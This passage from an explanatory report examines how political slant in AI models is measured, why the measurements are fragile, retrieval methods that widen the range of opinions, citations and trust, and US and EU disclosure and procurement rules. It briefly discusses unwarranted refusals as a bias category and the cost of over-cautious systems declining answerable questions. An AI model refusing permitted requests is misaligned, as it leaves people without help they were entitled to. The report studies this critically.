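The published paper covers ten models and reports that such stances are common and very similar across models. The 2025 preprint of *IssueBench* gives detailed results for eight of the ten. Each had a clear default on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had a clear default on 180 of the 212 issues and leaned to one side on 111 of those. The issues include 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which nearly everyone would want a negative stance. Even if all 25 are among the 111, GPT-4o mini leaned to one side on 86 other issues.

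The models differed most on Chinese politics. The largest version of Qwen, which a Chinese company developed, most often wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never negatively, while the other models leaned negative.

The researchers compared the models with voters on 20 issues from iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They scored each model and each party's voters from -1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 away from those of Democrats and 0.8 away from those of Republicans. On half the issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at -0.04, while the models scored around -0.5.

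"More extreme" can be misleading because the score counts how many texts take a side, not how strongly they argue for it. A model that always wrote mildly favourable essays would score 1. The volunteers on iSideWith also aren't a random sample of voters, and the researchers don't know whether the 20 issues are typical.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposite requests equally, such as a request for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and a request for one supporting the Republicans'. The test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for "even-handedness", meaning equally deep, engaged and well-supported help with both requests. It also recorded how often responses acknowledged opposing arguments and how often models refused.

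The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The top four are too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments most often, in 46% of its responses. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want opposing arguments.

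A model can score perfectly on paired requests and still give unbalanced answers to neutral questions. It could write equally good essays for and against raising taxes, yet recommend raising them whenever a user asked whether that was a good idea.

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and that charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

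OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure mainly reflects how rare political questions are. If one response in 1,000 were political, for example, up to a tenth of the political responses could show signs of bias.

The test also leaves out web search, because separate systems choose the sources. This means it can't detect slant from retrieved pages, such as the partisan "local news" sites that chatbots cited during the 2026 midterm campaign.

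### Ratings by users and by a newspaper

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and colleagues at Stanford showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers to political questions and asked about their slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the 180,126 judgements covered 24 models and 30 topics, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

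These ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to readers, not how many views it covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that, among seven models, those with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of -0.41. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that coverage is more than neutrality. The distinction is sound, but the correlation is poor evidence for it, because seven unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time.

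In June 2026, The Washington Post put the same researchers' questions to newer models, and a reporter checked each answer for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder. Grok gave the most right-leaning answers, but it gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built with conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

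The newspaper limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that this isn't how most people use Claude, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. But Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers. The limit may have shown which side a model puts first when it has to leave something out.

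Counting left-leaning answers doesn't show how well a model represents the public, because majorities of Americans side with the left on some questions and with the right on others. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, for example, although most Americans have supported it for decades.

What counts as "left" also depends on the country. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test in which several models answered a questionnaire for candidates in the 2022 Danish election and came out centrist or left of centre by Danish standards. The popular chatbots also tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote, which an average position on a scale would not show.

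### How far the measurements can be trusted

Multiple-choice questionnaires are convenient, but the results depend heavily on how the evaluator asks the questions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models gave different answers to the Political Compass Test depending on whether and how the prompt forced them to pick an option. Rewording the statements or letting the models write freely also changed the answers. Training on non-political text can move scores on the same test too, as earlier sections described.

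*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how politically loaded words affect models' answers. It tested ten models on ten subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones.

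Both averages combine very different rates. For the open-weight models, the reversal rate was 24.0% with multiple-choice questions and 9.8% with free text. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%.

Some change in the answers is reasonable, because "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean quite the same thing. But if a model's position depends on which word is used, it has no single stance for a test to measure. Assumptions built into a question moved the answers by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terminology. Answers also moved towards the user's politics when the prompt stated them. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points.

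Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found similar flexibility when they told seven open models to adopt 200,000 invented personas, most without an explicit political label. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the area of the Political Compass. A model's average position is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user will read.

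Realistic prompts can also mislead, because the wording of a topic may affect the answer. IssueBench's supposedly neutral topics include "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which sound like good causes. GPT-4o mini's favourable essays on them may reflect that wording as much as the model's politics. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a small study of three policy issues and three conflicts, supports this suspicion. In it, inserting topics into fixed templates overstated a model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase, most visibly when the request was neutral. People and AI judges also found prompts written in full by a language model more realistic than templates.

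Most large tests are run through an API, a connection for software, instead of the chat window ordinary users see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two and found that changing the API's instructions and settings did not reliably reproduce the chatbot's behaviour. The Washington Post used an API, so its percentages may not apply to the ChatGPT website.

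The judge can also be slanted. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge with these biases could misplace the centre for every system it scores.

Agreement between AI judges is only partly reassuring, because two models can share a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a response that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the rate of reversals in free text ranged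 from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge, although all three judges found that loaded wording moved the answers in the expected direction.

Many of these problems matter less when measuring the effect of a corpus. In the comparison with the base model described earlier, a loaded phrase or a lenient judge affects both systems' scores, so the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. But a corpus might make a model more sensitive to loaded words, so the prompts should include both sides' terms, and people should check some of the judge's decisions.

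### When two sides deserve equal space

In the newspaper's test, Gemini gave arguments for and against using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. No other model argued for conquest. Gemini scores higher for this when two-sided answers are counted, but many people would think the other models did better.

One reason to present both sides is respect for the reader. Andrew Hall, one of Westwood's co-authors at Stanford, said that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. Hall argued that most political questions depend on people's values as well as the facts, so no expert can settle them for everyone. Another reason is that when a company decides an issue is closed, its staff may be mistaking a consensus among people like themselves for a general one.

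Schaul reports a common scholarly argument that middle positions are still positions and tend to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, said that neutrality is only one value among several, and worried more about harm to vulnerable people.

The companies' own rules don't require balance on every question. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Deciding which questions qualify is hard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, under which a view is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Under the second condition, an answer should include a false claim if enough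 people believe it. If 60% of the public think the remedy relieves joint pain, that claim counts as reasonable even though large trials found no benefit over a placebo.

It helps to separate the factual part of a question from the part about values. Whether the remedy works better than a placebo is a factual question, and giving each side half the answer would suggest that the evidence is evenly divided. A good answer would say that the trials found no benefit, and could add that three specialists in ten disagree and explain why. Equal space would be right if two equally good trials had conflicted. Whether insurance should pay for a harmless treatment that some patients find comforting depends largely on values, so an answer should explain the main positions even if one is unpopular.

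The same division works for many political subjects. Evidence can show how much a carbon tax reduces emissions, but not how much today's taxpayers should pay for the benefit of people born in 2080. The method doesn't settle every dispute, because people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. But it prevents a disagreement about taxes from creating false doubt about the physics of warming, and it doesn't assume that people who accept the physics also agree about taxes.

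Equal space is also a crude measure even when balance is appropriate. Splitting an answer on gun control into two halves would leave out most of the six viewpoints that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Two paragraphs of the same length can differ in tone or in the strength of their arguments. Evaluators could test readers' impressions here too, by asking what percentage of specialists they think support the remedy. If readers guess 50% on average when the true figure is 30%, the answer has misrepresented expert opinion, even if it gave each side equal space.

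## What reduces the distortion, and how well does it work?

Retrieval is the easiest place to reduce a slant, because an operator can change which passages reach the model without retraining it. Developers can also partly correct a slant in training, for instance by mixing slanted examples with generic ones, as Graham and colleagues did. Other measures are meant to inform the system's readers or set rules for its buyers, without changing the system itself.

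### Searching for varied opinions

A retriever that ranks passages only by relevance may return five that make the same point. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) reviews two tests of this problem, BERDS and PIR. In BERDS, retrievers covered every perspective on a question in only 40% of cases. In PIR, they tended to favour passages that support a claim over those that oppose it.

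An old method called maximal marginal relevance tries to add variety by choosing passages one at a time and penalising any that resemble those already chosen:

$$\text{score}(d) = \lambda\, \text{sim}(d, q) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(d, s)$$

Here $d$ is a candidate passage, $q$ is the question, $S$ is the set of passages chosen so far, and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and variety.

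Agrawal and colleagues point out that this can reduce the variety of opinions, because opposite views on a subject often use similar words. Suppose the system has already chosen "the remedy relieves joint pain", and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The passage "the remedy does not relieve joint pain" has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.95 to the chosen passage, so it scores -0.025. A passage about growing the plant, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.10. The system chooses the passage about growing the plant, and the answer leaves out the dissenting view.

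Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon instead had a language model label the opinions in each document before indexing it. For each topic the document mentions, the model records the writer's attitude, the strength of that attitude and the kind of evidence the writer gives. The system then stores a separate entry for each topic, so a complaint about hotel breakfasts is no longer lost in a long review that mostly praises the pool.

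They tested this on more than 10,000 posts from a forum for online sellers and 6,256 reviews of three hotels. For each question, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the opinions in the top 20 results and those in the whole collection. A smaller distance means the results reflect the collection's opinions better.

| Collection | Ordinary index | Index with opinion labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
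| Seller forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | -18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | -40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | -24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | -48% |

In 48 blind comparisons on the forum data, evaluators preferred the answers from the labelled index 79.2% of the time. The evaluators were colleagues of the researchers, and they judged only which answer better reflected a diverse range of opinions, so the comparisons did not measure accuracy.

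Some of the improvement probably comes from better relevance. On the forum, the share of results that mentioned the topic rose from 24.8% to 35.4%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting documents by topic without opinion labels produced a wider spread of attitudes than the full method. The researchers also chose topics that people disagreed on, which may exaggerate the benefit for ordinary questions.

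A language model must process every document for this method, but the researchers' experiments cost only about $2,500 in total. The method also narrowed the range of authors. On the forum, the results covered 68.1% of business-size categories, down from 78.3%. Most of the lost variety came from irrelevant posts, and among posts that mentioned the topic, coverage rose from 42.9% to 47.0%.

A more basic limitation is that the method treats the collection as the standard. If it worked perfectly on the remedy archive, every set of five passages would contain four favourable ones and one sceptical one, even though only three specialists in ten think the remedy works. This would still improve on random selection, which leaves out the sceptics a third of the time. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may be a biased sample, and they did not test political or medical text. Wu and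 Saxena's filter for one-sided passages has a similar weakness, since it can't add views the collection lacks.

### Labels for readers

An operator could also show readers where each passage comes from and which side it takes. In the remedy archive, a label might read "customer's story, favourable, from a seller's newsletter". Agrawal and colleagues generate labels that include the writer's attitude and whether the evidence is personal experience, hearsay or data, but they use these labels for searching and did not test whether readers benefit from seeing them.

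They do make a good argument for openness. A filter could remove the fringe views that some people worry will spread if a system retrieves varied opinions, but users can't tell what a hidden filter has removed, which makes its bias "invisible rather than absent".

Labels would tell readers when a source is partisan, which the chatbots in NewsGuard's election audit almost never did. But Abolghasemi found that labels can also sway which sources a model cites, so it may be safer to show them only to the reader. Somebody also has to decide what counts as favourable or partisan, and a wrong label could discredit a sound source.

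### Declining to answer

A retriever ranks the passages in its collection, so there is always a top result, even when no passage answers the question. If somebody asks whether a herbal remedy is safe with a blood thinner and no passage discusses this, the system may retrieve a passage that calls the remedy "gentle and natural" and answer that it is safe. A better system would reply that its collection doesn't cover the question.

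TAIRC's *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues that tested retrieval systems on six kinds of unanswerable request, including vague questions, questions with a false premise and questions outside the collection. No configuration was best on every dataset at both answering answerable requests and rejecting unanswerable ones.

A more cautious system also rejects more answerable questions. Suppose patients ask 100 questions, and the archive can answer 70 of them.

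| | Lenient system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers answerable questions | 68 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Answers unanswerable questions | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Share of its answers with no basis in the archive | 21% | 5% |

The cautious system is much safer for questions about drug interactions, but it declines to answer 14 people the archive could have helped. Declining also doesn't correct the archive's main fault. The archive has many passages about whether the remedy relieves pain, so the system will answer that question, and answer it wrongly.

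### How citations affect trust

Citations should let readers catch the system's errors. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to citations. They had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. GPT-4 wrote the answers without using the cited pages. A program then searched Google for pages related to each answer, and for some people it replaced these with links from other participants' questions.

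| Citations shown | Average trust | People who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that using random ones instead reduced this gain by 0.27 points.

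The evidence that random citations raised trust is weak, although the claim appears in the paper's abstract and other writers have repeated it. The two estimates leave a rise of only about 0.13 points for random citations, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings puts the margin of error at about 0.2 points. The true margin is probably wider because each person gave ten ratings. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that relevant citations raise trust, but random ones may have had no effect.

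Ding and colleagues found that people who moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, tended to give lower trust ratings. TAIRC says these people "opened and examined" the citations and then reported less trust, but the study did not record whether anyone opened a citation. The finding is also a correlation. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, which is how the researchers interpret the result.

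Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Those who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less. This suggests that citations give readers limited protection, although people might check more carefully when an answer affects their health or money. Even careful checking can't reveal evidence that the collection leaves out.

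### Datasheets and the European summary

Publishing information about a corpus lets experts look for a slant on behalf of readers who don't check. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and filtered the data, and what it is suitable for. The designers of the Bank of English kept records of this kind, which later helped a team correct for the corpus's excess of fiction.

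Commercial developers usually disclose much less. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, whose published description mentions "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and human trainers. Hickok argues that outsiders can't tell from such a description whether a model was trained on politically slanted or historically inaccurate text.

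The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), this duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, starting with new models, and the EU published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. In the template, companies are asked to name large public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the top 10% of scraped website domains by amount of content taken.

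An outsider could compare that list with ratings of news outlets, much as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for a public corpus. This might reveal, for example, that a developer had scraped hardly any conservative newspapers. But it would be a poor test of balance, because the template doesn't require developers to report how much they took from each site. Two developers could list the same 400 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning outlets, even if one took equal amounts from both groups and the other took 100 times as much from one side.

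A list of domains also doesn't show what the text contains or where it first appeared. Most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found did not come from known government or news sites, so it would be very hard to spot from domain names. The summary covers only training content, so it can't show which pages a chatbot will retrieve next week.

Publishing the whole corpus works much better than publishing a summary. Because Olmo 3's training corpus is public, Ceron and colleagues could classify samples of its documents and count how many leaned each way, which no summary would have allowed. But a developer that trains on copyrighted books or licensed news often can't republish them. Letting independent researchers search a private corpus and publish only the totals would avoid much of that problem.

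### American rules for government purchases

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

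The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask about training, hidden instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of opposed political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

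These are mostly duties to disclose, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted when the guidance appeared. The guidance sets no minimum score for models and names no standard test. It also doesn't require a list of training sources, which Hickok considers a serious gap. A company could meet the minimum requirements without revealing anything about the balance of its corpus.

The case for such rules is that a government serves people of every party and can reasonably refuse to pay for a partisan tool. An agency is also a large enough customer to obtain information that ordinary users can't. Schaul's test of chatbots showed that the concern about bias has some basis. Unlike the Chinese standards for training text, the American rules cover only what the government buys, so companies may sell other models to everyone else.

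The main objection is that the government then decides what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma and offers no example from the right. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. A company that sells one model to both the government and the public might also adjust it for everyone to protect its government contracts.

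Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, is an obvious test of officials' fairness. Hickok's organisation and other groups complained that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. In March 2026, Hickok wrote that the administration was expanding Grok's use anyway. Hickok is a party to the complaint, but the guidance does allow this, because vendors evaluate their own models and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The company's 18-month contract dates from September 2025, so it could run until March 2027 without the new terms. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the administration extends it.

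Requiring neutrality by contract has proved difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, received more than 75 comments on its draft AI clause in the summer of 2026. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reports that companies found the term "unbiased AI principles" vague. A contractors' association said that firms reselling another company's model can't guarantee its neutrality.

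The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly drops that term, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. They also have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

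This requires less of contractors but leaves the government with wide discretion. The government may test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. A clear published test would constrain officials as well as companies. The clause will still go through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so its wording could change.

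The Pentagon has kept the original principles. On 20 October, it sent its buyers template contract language and told them compliance is mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates are flexible, so two offices could ask for quite different evidence of neutrality.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has made models more balanced. Schaul's test, run 11 months after the order, still found a strong lean in several models, but it used commercial versions, and many of the contract rules came later. Political pressure has continued. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that political bias in AI models threatens free speech (Zimmermann, 2026, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*). In an opinion piece for *The New Republic*, Molloy (2026) accused Vance of overlooking Musk, whom Molloy considers the clearest offender.

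### Openly partisan tools

The American order allows partisan judgments that the user asks for or can easily see. People often defend party newspapers on similar grounds. Readers of a socialist or conservative paper know what to expect, and a country with several such papers can have a livelier debate than one where every editor aims for the same middle position. By this reasoning, a church, a union or a political party may build a chatbot on its own texts, provided it says so. Such a chatbot may even mislead users less than one falsely presented as neutral.

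A common reply is that a chatbot's tone hides how its sources were selected. Readers can see which stories a newspaper's editors chose for the front page and compare them with another paper's. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, usually in the same calm tone whether it draws on one source or 50. Newspaper readers never see the stories an editor rejected, but it is still easier to learn a paper's habits by reading it every day than to infer a chatbot's sources from scattered answers.

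A partisan brand does not tell users enough about an AI tool's sources or answers. Truth Social's connection to Donald Trump is obvious, but its users still have to work out which sources its search tool leaves out. A brand can also mislead users. Gab's supposedly conservative Arya mostly made left-leaning arguments in Schaul's test.

The newspaper comparison suits retrieval better than training. The owner of a search tool can publish the full list of sources and put a notice beside every answer, and users can ask another tool the same question. A trained slant is harder to disclose because the model's owner may not know how far it extends. For example, a user who chose Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics model for its answers on tax would have no warning that its answers on prisons had shifted too.

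Disclosing a slant doesn't excuse false statements either. If the remedy archive's chatbot began every answer with "This service searches a collection made by supporters of the remedy", patients would know whose opinion they were getting, but they would still need to be told that large trials found no benefit over a placebo.
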